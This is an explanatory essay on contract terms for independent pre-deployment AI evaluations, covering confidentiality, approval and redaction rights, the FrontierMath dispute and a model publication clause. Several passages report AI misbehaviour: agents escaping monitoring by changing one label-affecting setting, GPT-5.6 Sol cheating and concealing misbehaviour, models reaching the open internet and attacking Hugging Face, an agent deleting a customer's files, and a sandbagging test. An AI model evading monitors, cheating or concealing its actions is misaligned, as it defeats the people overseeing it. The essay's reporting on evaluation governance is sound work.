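| Results from the released version | With OpenAI's written approval | Without consent, on the wording of the contract | Without consent |
| Results from the variant without safeguards | With OpenAI's written approval | With OpenAI's written approval | Without consent, unless they reveal a trade secret |
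| Raw reasoning traces from the released version | With OpenAI's written approval | Unclear, so approval is the safe course | Without consent, unless they reveal a trade secret |
| Answers to the questionnaire | With OpenAI's written approval | With OpenAI's written approval, unless the answers have become public | Without consent, unless they reveal a trade secret |

In the last column, the two years are assumed to have begun on 1 March 2026 for everything. If they began when the model produced each output, a result from 20 April 2026 would stay confidential until 20 April 2028.

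The reasoning traces are the hardest results to classify. The version that produced them is public after 1 May, which supports letting the evaluator publish them. But the evaluator could read them only because OpenAI gave it access that customers lack, and OpenAI might argue that raw traces reveal how it trains its models. Traces from the unreleased variant are easier to classify because they follow the same rule as its other results.

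OpenAI may let an evaluator publish statistics about reasoning traces even if it refuses to let the evaluator publish the traces themselves. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites these figures as useful evidence for readers. An evaluator should request approval for the statistics and the text separately, because the statistics reveal much less about the model's training than verbatim reasoning would.

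A single sentence in the report can combine material covered by different confidentiality rules. Suppose the evaluator wants to write in June 2026 that the public model refused nine of ten dangerous requests, while the variant gave useful answers to eight. Under the researcher terms, it can publish the first half without consent but not the second. If it publishes only the first half, readers may conclude that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, when the evaluator has found that only the safeguards stop the model from sharing it. Similarly, if the evaluator judges the risk to be low because of OpenAI's answers about monitoring, it can state that judgement, as long as doing so does not reveal the answers, but it cannot explain why it reached it.

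Under the researcher terms, the safest way to publish is to repeat the tests through an ordinary account after the launch, which OpenAI's survey answers also allow. Under the supplier terms, whether an evaluator may publish the repeat tests depends on whether they count as work for OpenAI, so the contract should state that they don't.

OpenAI's playbook also recommends that reports give details such as the model's settings, its tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Read broadly, that exception could cover every item on the list. Before testing begins, the evaluator and the developer could agree on which of these details the evaluator may always publish, and list them in an annex to their contract.

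### What other developers have disclosed

No comparable contract text from another developer appears to be public. The Future of Life Institute asks companies which publication arrangements apply to their evaluators, but the companies choose from a list of short descriptions, so their answers do not show what evaluators must keep confidential, with what exceptions or for how long.

In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic answered that evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction. METR, for example, released a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Google DeepMind answered only that it had provided its own summary of the findings on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's terms were unspecified, and the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral models before release.

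Information about a developer's external testing can also change between editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that xAI allowed publication after review, and that the Chinese developer Z.ai let evaluators publish without approval once a model was released. By summer 2026, the index listed xAI's external testing as unspecified in its system card, and Z.ai reported that it had commissioned none.

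More is public about bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. For its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to defeat the model's safeguards on all five test questions. Participants had to sign an NDA covering every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Anthropic also requires an NDA for its model safety bounty, but lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, though it expects advance notice.

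Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires people who report ordinary security flaws to keep them confidential until the company gives written notice. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing, and it lets researchers report similar flaws in other companies' services. A contracted evaluator would benefit from the same freedom, since OpenAI's supplier terms restrict how suppliers use what they learn as well as whether they disclose it.

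Developers can also promise to protect the evaluator's secrets. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor retains evaluators' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers this on request when technically feasible, but warned that it is not always possible before release. An evaluator with secret test questions should agree with the developer on logging and retention before sending any of them.

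OpenAI may have changed its published terms since then, but in 2026 it was still referring the Future of Life Institute to the November 2025 excerpts. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to third-party testing after models had reached the open internet during outside evaluations. The topics it listed concerned security and incident reporting rather than publication.

### When the relationship itself is secret

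A definition that covers any information about a developer can also cover the developer's involvement. This happened to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a set that Epoch planned to hold back.

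Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement in FrontierMath. According to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored just over 25 per cent on the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2 per cent.

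On the day of the o3 announcement, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. But Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The mathematicians had signed NDAs themselves, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems in case they leaked.

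Epoch gave two accounts of what its contract had allowed. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, replied to the post that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. In its official account, Epoch said it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but could have told the contributing mathematicians, without breaking the contract, that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch should have made being open with them a condition of the deal.

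The secrecy also affected what readers could infer from o3's score, because in December they did not know that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. Commenters replied that the company could still use the problems to choose between experimental versions of a model, which would fit the model to the test without training on it. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

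Epoch was always free to test any model on FrontierMath and publish the results, but this did not protect its credibility, because readers also needed to know who had paid for the benchmark and who had the answers. A contract should let the evaluator disclose these facts from its first publication.

Outside participants, rather than the developer, sometimes ask for confidentiality. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, partner organisations look for vulnerabilities in software. Techzine reported in 2026 that the partners asked for confidentiality at the start because they feared attackers would target them. Anthropic later told them they could disclose their participation and share their findings.

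### How METR keeps confidences

After the FrontierMath dispute, one commenter proposed that research organisations answer direct questions about undisclosed funders with "yes", "no" or "can't reply". A switch from "no" to "can't reply" would be a clue, as it is with denials about access to models. METR's confidentiality policy, which it described publicly in February 2026, deals with the same problem by giving staff standard replies to sensitive questions. New employees practise these replies in mock interviews.

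METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed" (visible only to a named group inside METR). The levels cover its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding, as well as its access to unreleased models. Information about unreleased models, including the testing schedule, is among the most restricted. METR shares its own methods, tasks and software more widely within the organisation and eventually publishes much of this work.

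METR staff put the confidentiality level at the start of document and Slack channel names, so nobody has to remember it. They cannot share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. For each evaluation, METR also makes a copy of its testing and analysis code that only the people on that evaluation can open. Staff use the animal codenames for developers too, as in the "playful-panda lab". METR logs and reviews each slip and near miss.

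OpenAI's supplier terms require evaluators to adopt procedures against unauthorised disclosure, and METR's policy is an example of such procedures. Labels and separate teams can also help an evaluator publish. With labels, it can tell which facts in a draft report came from the developer and which it already had. If it needs to show that some staff reached a conclusion independently, its access records can help prove that they never saw the confidential material.

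The policy also limits what METR's staff may say about AI companies in general. They must base any comment on public information and make clear that they are doing so. A staff member may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests of autonomy. But except in official communications, staff should not say that a particular company has nothing close to a certain ability, or that no company has anything close to it.

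The rule exists because listeners know METR sees models before the public does. If a METR researcher says at a conference that no company can automate a certain task, the audience may take it as a report on unreleased models, even if the researcher was thinking only of public ones. The rule prevents such leaks, but it also keeps some of the best-informed people outside the companies from correcting a false rumour in conversation. The public has to wait for METR's official statements, which need the developer's consent if they rely on confidential information.

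## Deciding what power the developer has over the report

After testing, the evaluator sends the developer a draft, and the contract determines what the developer can do with it. The contract may let the developer remove only certain details or stop the whole report, regardless of how broadly it defines confidential information.

A finding from METR's first embedded assessment illustrates the difference. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could avoid monitoring by changing one setting that affected the label. METR did publish this finding, but the table shows what a developer could have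 done with one like it under each possible power, from strongest to weakest.

| Power | What the developer could do with the finding |
|---|---|
| Approval right | Refuse consent for good, or until the evaluator rewrites the sentence |
| Exit clause | Stop the whole report, so that the public learns at most that an assessment took place |
| Redaction right | Remove the name of the setting or, if the grounds are broad enough, the entire finding |
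| Comment right | Argue that the setting affects only some agents, and leave the evaluator to decide |
| Advance notice | Close the gap and prepare a reply before publication |
| None | Read the finding when everyone else does |

### Approval rights and exit clauses

An approval right protects the developer against leaks that nobody foresaw. Two facts that are harmless on their own may together reveal how the developer trains its models. If it can refuse consent for any reason, it can block that combination without having listed it in advance. But this freedom is also easy to abuse. The developer can refuse because a finding is embarrassing, or leave the draft unanswered until after the launch, when fewer people care. It can also offer its consent in return for softer wording, and readers of the signed report can't tell that anyone negotiated over it.

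Contract terms can limit the developer's right to refuse approval. A closed list allows refusal only on grounds named in the contract. A deadline requires the developer to answer within, say, ten working days, and a deemed consent term treats silence after the deadline as approval. A duty to give written reasons requires the developer to identify the passage it objects to and the ground it relies on. Together, these terms leave the developer with little more than a right to redact, so the evaluator could ask for a redaction right explicitly instead.

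Developers can fairly object that deemed consent could let a secret out because one lawyer was ill. To guard against this, the contract can require the evaluator to send a reminder to a second named person before the deadline. The evaluator should withhold instructions for making a weapon whether or not the developer replies.

Under the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer can block the findings, but the purpose and dates of the assessment still become public. This could persuade a nervous company to let outside evaluators in for the first time. The clause is also harder to misuse quietly than an approval right, because the developer can't suppress one number without blocking the whole report, and everyone can see that the report is missing. But the developer can still threaten to use the clause unless the evaluator drops the number. And if the developer can decide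 after reading the draft, it will tend to block the worst results.

The best protection is for the developer's right to exit to expire before it sees any results, so its decision can't depend on them. A developer that insists on being able to exit later could at least agree to do so only in writing and only for the whole report, and to let the evaluator announce the exit.

### Redaction, comment and notice

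A redaction right lets a developer protect particular secrets without blocking the rest of the report, so its effect depends mainly on the permitted grounds for redaction. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour on site. The two sides agreed on a description of the work's scope and terms that OpenAI could not redact. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Nearly everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so a redaction right that broad comes close to an approval right. The investigators did describe their methods, evidence and limited access, and explained how much the redactions mattered, but the terms did not guarantee that they could.

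Contracts can also bar the developer from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. That rule is hard to enforce on its own, because a company can have two motives for the same deletion and will mention only the acceptable one. It helps to require a written reason for each redacted passage, so that the evaluator can check whether the passage fits the reason without having to guess at the motive.

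The developer's right to comment exists to catch mistakes. An outsider can easily misread an internal log, and a false claim about a new model may spread further than its correction. Because the evaluator decides what to do with the comments, the developer can abuse this right mainly by using up time, for instance by sending two hundred objections on the last evening. A single round of comments with a fixed deadline prevents that, and the parties can still agree to do more. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood two extra visits to clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report, and the investigation grew from two planned days to six.

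Advance notice gives the developer time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. Some repairs are quick. When METR found a bug that had left some activity by Anthropic's agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Other repairs take months, and a developer could hold up a report indefinitely by leaving a repair unfinished. The contract should therefore set the length of the delay and apply it only to the details an attacker needs. Advance notice also lets the developer publish a more favorable account first, which the evaluator can prevent by agreeing on a common publication date with the developer.

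Companies may share secrets with an evaluator even if they get only notice of its report and no right to approve it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared secrets on those terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

Independent researchers usually publish without developer review. An evaluator under an NDA should hesitate to ask to do the same, because it would then bear the whole risk of revealing something it didn't realise was secret.

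### A legal right and an informal understanding

METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol open with the same note on independence, because OpenAI had to approve both. OpenAI also lists METR's earlier report on GPT-5 among the publications it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy.

METR could freely publish any part of its Sol evaluation that relied only on information that was already public. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so publishing the rest depended on an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidentiality.

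The Codex-Max report shows which conclusions those might be. METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes and projected that OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours over the next six months, which it judged too low for the catastrophic risks it was considering. METR listed the assurances from OpenAI that it had relied on, including one that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. For the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, the entry reads only "OpenAI shared confidential information related to our assumptions." Outsiders can run their own tests on the released model, but they can't check this part of the argument, which is also the part OpenAI would have had the clearest right to block.

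METR understood the review as a check for confidentiality and intellectual property, whereas OpenAI says it reviews and approves such work "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Checking accuracy can mean correcting a date, but it can also mean disputing whether METR should have counted Sol's cheating as failure, a choice on which METR's time-horizon estimate depended. METR would decide that question if OpenAI had only a right to comment, but with a right to approve, OpenAI could refuse consent until METR accepted its position.

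Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. It let METR report that Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. But both reports were reassuring on the main question. METR found Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, and concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, so neither report shows how OpenAI would treat a finding that it was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model.

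METR accepts the arrangement for a practical reason. It wanted to try out methods without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship, and it called the Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward". Negotiating a contract can easily take longer than the time evaluators get with a model. But the understanding would fit into one sentence of the contract: "OpenAI may withhold approval only to protect confidential information." A developer that means to keep the understanding gives up little by signing that sentence, so a refusal would help the evaluator judge whether the developer means to keep it.

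Not every developer has the right to approve a report. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic mentioned only review and possible redaction, which is a weaker power, but that answer doesn't show what METR agreed to for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR publishes its current principles for working with AI companies and promises to disclose in each report any conflict of interest it could not remove. The best guide to a particular evaluation is a note on independence like the one for Sol, because it describes the terms that applied.

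### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have started to agree among themselves on the terms they will accept. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest, planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations at its launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. The listed speakers included people from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the RAND Corporation, and none represented an AI developer.

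The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained how it applies each part. For analytic autonomy, SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

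SecureBio also withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm. It identifies them with a reference set called BioTIER or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, so the developer doesn't decide what is too dangerous to publish. This matters because danger is the most persuasive reason for a redaction and the hardest for readers to check.

Confidentiality is a less precise ground. Developers may point out "confidential business information", while SecureBio undertakes to withhold "protected intellectual property". A launch date is confidential business information but hardly intellectual property. The two sides might also disagree about whether a refusal rate that competitors would like to know is confidential. A contract should use one term and define it.

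Other parts of SecureBio's practice make it harder for a developer to influence a report indirectly. SecureBio never accepts payment that depends on results. It discloses whether it received any funding and which versions of the model it could use. It also discloses in the report if access was too limited to assess something important, so a developer that gives poor access can't present the result as evidence that the model is safe.

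SecureBio can promise to follow these principles, but publishing them doesn't bind a developer. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and OpenAI's published contract excerpts require written approval. If SecureBio signed such terms, OpenAI would have a legal power that SecureBio rejects in its principles, and SecureBio's main defence would be to turn down the work or refuse to put its name to an altered report. That defence is stronger when evaluators act together. A developer can replace one evaluator that insists on editorial control, but it would struggle to replace all of them, at least in fields such as virology where few organisations have the expertise.

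Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to replicate it where feasible. Neither is possible if the developer can redact the model version or the tools used in a test.

### What developers ask for

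Developers tend to describe outside assessment as a supplement to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outsiders can, "where appropriate", support internal reviews of a model's dangerous capabilities and of the safeguards against them. If an assessment is mainly for the developer, publication is an extra benefit, and it seems natural for the developer to control it. But an assessment meant to reassure the public can't do so if the developer controls its publication.

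OpenAI wants to enable publication that advances understanding of safety without compromising confidential information, and it cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as examples. It also wants time to fix problems before publication, which is one of the seven principles that Constantin reported.

There are good reasons to hear the developer's objections before publication. The developer knows better than anyone which details are secret, and it may share more if it can check the draft. A mistaken claim about a model could also do lasting commercial harm if published around a launch. But these reasons do not justify letting the developer judge its own objections or refuse publication without explanation.

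Developers and evaluators already agree on much of what a report should contain. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the methods used to draw out a model's abilities and the checks on the results, as well as the tools and computing budget. The annex of details that the evaluator may always publish could also include those methods and checks.

### Terms for embedded assessors

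Embedded assessors need stronger publication rights than outside testers because the public cannot repeat work that relies on internal records such as incident logs. Anyone with an ordinary account can repeat an outside tester's work on a released model.

On 12 September 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The team would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors.

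Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei also proposed limits on redaction. The developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Legal privilege, which mainly protects communications between a company and its lawyers, is a fairly settled category, and so is information that the company has promised a third party to keep secret.

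"Commercially sensitive" is much broader. A poor safety result may lose a company customers, which makes it commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense, so only the ban on hiding unfavourable findings would stop the developer from removing it. Even a developer acting in good faith can remove a great deal on this ground, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment showed. "Trade secret" would be a narrower term, since information can be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret.

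Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on the same day as Amodei's announcement. Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in November, it said the programme fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger promise, and hoped to be wrong. OpenAI says the programme's published protocols include sections on dispute resolution and on publication and disclosure periods. Transluce set out what it expected to publish, and on what conditions, before its staff moved in. If the report never appears or contains much less than expected, readers can compare the outcome with that plan.

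A chief executive's pledge gives an evaluator no enforceable right to publish, but legislation could. In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access as the third principle. Until such a law exists, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms.

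Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the fullest account of what those terms could be. They distinguish four levels of public disclosure:

1. The public learns nothing, not even that an assessment took place. The developer risks no leak or embarrassment, and faces no outside pressure to fix what the evaluators found.
2. The evaluator announces the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the assessment, but no findings. This may mislead people into thinking that the developer passed.
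3. The evaluator publishes a summary of the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations. Readers can't examine the evidence, and the parties may argue over what belongs in a summary. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because it did no damage, even though it exposed a serious weakness.
4. The evaluator publishes a detailed report with its methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions. The report can also summarise the contract terms and any limits they placed on the evaluator. This takes the most work to review and carries the greatest risk of exposing secrets.

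The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, which matches the default schedule in California's SB 53 for reporting assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of AI. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state in the report whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would publish a response explaining which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the others. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that more detail makes participation less attractive to developers. They still give priority to guarantees that a developer cannot block the findings, since an exit clause can reduce even the most detailed report to the second level.

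They also want the parties to settle four other matters before work begins: access, information security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Each can affect the report as much as the publication clause does. For example, an evaluator that works on a company laptop and may take no copies off site can't quote the logs in its report, even if its contract grants full editorial control. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine its independence. One solution is to let the evaluator deposit its notes with a neutral third party, an arrangement called escrow.

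An evaluator's independence can suffer even when the developer has no formal power over the text. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer, or whose organisation needs the next contract, may soften a draft before the developer sees it. The paper suggests disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating staff between assessments, and imposing a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor. American rules already require such waiting periods in auditing and bank supervision. Disclosure is less burdensome than rotation and waiting periods, which could leave too few evaluators to do the work because the field has few qualified people. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded work, evaluators should also avoid significant commercial ties to the developer.

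### A model clause

The following clause lets the developer comment on the report, make limited redactions and briefly delay publication for security repairs. The time periods are suggestions, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to the rest of the contract and its governing law.

1. *"The evaluator decides what the report concludes and how it is worded."* This is editorial control. It comes first so that every power the developer has must appear as an exception to it.

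2. *"The evaluator will send the developer the full draft ten working days before publication. The developer may point out errors by that date. The evaluator will consider them and decide whether to make changes."* The developer gets one round of comments. If the evaluator receives the model only days before launch, the parties can shorten the period or publish after the launch.

3. *"The developer may require the removal only of information that (a) would help someone attack a computer system or cause serious physical harm, (b) is a trade secret, (c) is legally privileged, or (d) belongs to a third party to whom the developer already owed confidentiality when this agreement began."* This closed list follows Amodei's four grounds but replaces "commercially sensitive" with "trade secret". The date in (d) stops the developer from creating a new duty of confidentiality after it has seen the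 results.

4. *"The developer may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable, or remove any fact listed in the annex."* The annex should cover the model version, the dates and type of access, the tools, the number of attempts, any payment, and this clause itself. Readers can then see what power the developer had.

5. *"Each request must identify the passage, name the ground, explain in writing why it applies, and propose the smallest change that would solve the problem."* A developer worried about an exact figure might have to accept a range, for example, and could not delete the paragraph around it.

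6. *"If the developer has not replied by the deadline, and the evaluator has sent one reminder to the second contact at least two working days earlier, the developer has consented."* Under this deemed consent term, delay no longer works as a veto. It doesn't oblige the evaluator to publish anything, so the evaluator can still withhold dangerous details.

7. *"If the evaluator disputes a request, an independent reviewer named in this agreement will decide within five working days. The evaluator may publish the undisputed parts in the meantime."* The reviewer must be able to see confidential material, so the parties should choose someone and have that person sign an NDA before testing begins. Without this term, a dispute over grounds would go to court or, more likely, to whichever side could afford to wait.

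8. *"If the report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, the developer may delay publication of the details needed to exploit it by up to 30 days."* The evaluator can still report at once that the weakness exists and how serious it is, unless that alone would tell an attacker where to look. In that case the delay covers those facts too.

9. *"The evaluator will mark each redaction and state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. The developer may not change that statement."* If the developer could edit the materiality statement, it could make a heavily cut report look complete.

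10. *"Ending this agreement does not affect the evaluator's right to publish. Where this clause conflicts with another term, including any term that requires the developer's approval, this clause applies."* The first sentence rules out an exit clause. The second is easy to forget. An evaluator could negotiate everything above and still find a general approval right in the nondisclosure agreement that it signed on the first day.

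A small evaluator may not get all of this. If the developer insists on a right to approve the report, the evaluator should at least keep the right to publish the clause that grants it.

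## Carrying out the review and marking what was removed

A contract gives the developer certain powers over the draft, but the two organisations still have to apply them to particular sentences. METR's published accounts of its work with Anthropic, together with the contract terms already discussed, suggest a workable order. The developer first identifies what must stay secret, and the evaluator then decides whether its report is still sound without that material.

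### The review, step by step

The evaluator starts by marking and numbering every non-public item in the draft, even a single figure or the name of an internal tool. For each item, the evaluator records where the information came from and which conclusions rely on it. The evaluator should also mark sentences that only imply something confidential. For example, competitors can infer from "The model improved less than its training budget would suggest" that the budget was large, even though the sentence contains no figures. If the developer has to search the draft for secrets itself, a lawyer working in a hurry will tend to object to whole passages.

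For each item, the developer then either accepts it or asks for its removal, naming the ground and proposing replacement text. Factual corrections belong on a separate list, because the evaluator may reject a correction but has to honour a valid redaction. UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports, Remediation and Reassessment* sets a similar boundary for tests of medical AI. A company may check the draft's facts about its system, version, configuration, workflow and test conditions, but it does not control the ratings or conclusions.

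Rewording can settle many disputes, for instance by replacing a tool's name with "an internal tool". If that fails, the independent reviewer named in the contract decides. If the contract names nobody, the evaluator can at least ask someone at the developer who isn't responsible for the model's launch to decide.

Next, the evaluator rereads the draft without the removed items and checks each conclusion. Some conclusions will rest on evidence that readers can't see, and the report should say so beside each one. In the worst case, a removal makes a conclusion misleading, for example when the report gives the public model's refusals but omits the dangerous answers of the version without safeguards. The evaluator then has to rewrite the conclusion, drop it, or refuse to publish under its own name.

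The evaluator reports the result of this check in the materiality statement and needs to make clear whether its conclusions depend on evidence readers can't see. The sentence "The redactions did not change our conclusions" leaves this unclear, because it may mean only that the evaluator kept its conclusions after cutting the evidence. METR, for example, published the main conclusions of its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic without much of the evidence behind them.

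Finally, the published text marks each place where material was removed, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for the removal. A short note at the top explains what the developer was allowed to do and what it did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) opens with such a note. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR added that the report describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

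The note has to match the terms of the engagement, which can differ even between the same two organisations. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) told readers of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They reported no redactions, no changed conclusions, and some minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. They had begun work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future. In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR rules out any changes that it "considered problematic", but doesn't say whether OpenAI removed anything.

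### Valid grounds and embarrassment

A developer can have a good reason to withhold the fact that readers most need. In its first pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe, Anthropic redacted its estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown between models. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would produce the same performance if the algorithms had stayed the same. The estimate was a trade secret that could help competitors, but METR needed it to judge whether Claude Opus 4 was a dramatic leap over its predecessor.

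In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the estimate should stay secret, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR said these were the only redactions material to its assessment. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, so the final report described the kind of information METR had received without disclosing it.

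Security can justify withholding details for longer than one might expect. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable its monitoring of AI agents, but described them only in the unredacted version. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wanted to keep the details out of search indexes and training data. A later model could use them to learn how to escape monitoring, so publishing them may be dangerous even after a particular weakness is fixed. The commentary called the decision reasonable but "a notable extra gap in transparency". Readers of the public version can still learn that the weaknesses exist and are simple to exploit, which is the information that bears on Anthropic's safety.

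Hazardous information is harder to summarise. If a model correctly solves a problem in growing a dangerous virus, an evaluator may want to print the answer to prove that it would help someone grow the virus, but printing it would also give that help to anyone who wanted it. Without the answer, readers have to trust the evaluator's grade. The evaluator can give them more reason to trust it by explaining how it graded answers, how many specialists checked this one, and how specialists without the model performed on the same question.

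Legal privilege protects advice, but developers can easily stretch it to cover the events that the advice is about. If a developer's lawyer writes a memo about whether the developer must report an incident, the developer can remove the lawyer's reasoning, but the incident isn't privileged just because a lawyer wrote about it. A customer whose files were deleted by an AI agent may have insisted that the developer keep its name secret. The report can omit the name and still describe the deletion, unless so few companies fit the description that readers could identify the customer.

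Embarrassment is not a valid reason to remove a finding, but it often accompanies one. An evaluator can test a request by asking whether the developer would make it if the result were flattering. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of Claude Code from 10 per cent coverage to nearly 100, and it published the unflattering 10 per cent figure. A company could have argued that publishing the figure would let a misbehaving agent know its chances of escaping notice. But a developer that would gladly publish a figure of 100 per cent can't easily claim that 10 per cent is a security secret.

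This test doesn't settle every case, because some information is dangerous only when the finding is unfavorable. For example, an evaluator has a bypass method to withhold only if a monitor can be bypassed. In such cases, the evaluator can report the problem and leave out the instructions for exploiting it.

### GPT-5: the developer reviews the evaluator's text

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 went through OpenAI's review before publication. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed three kinds of material that METR had redacted:

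- further details and specific language about the "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The list gives only the kinds of material removed, so readers don't know how many passages METR cut or how long they were. Sato's assurance doesn't settle whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. If they did, they most likely depended on the checklist, since an evaluator that asks a developer to confirm an assumption usually plans to rely on the answer. The missing reasoning extracts make it harder to check METR's interpretation of the model's behaviour. The context about the interim report matters mostly to readers who want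 to know what OpenAI had learned from METR before releasing GPT-5 on 7 August.

METR disclosed more about its checklist when it later reviewed Anthropic's pilot report. It printed all the assumptions it had asked Anthropic about but withheld the answers, including whether Anthropic had confirmed each one. Readers could see, for example, that METR had asked whether the model had ever appeared to underperform deliberately during training. An expert who thinks METR missed an important question can point it out. Evaluators write these questions themselves, so a developer seldom has a good reason to keep them secret.

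### Opus 4.6: the evaluator reviews the developer's text

The roles were reversed for Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic decided what to remove, and METR read the unredacted version and told the public whether the cuts were fair. METR could not restore a passage, but it could say publicly that a label was wrong.

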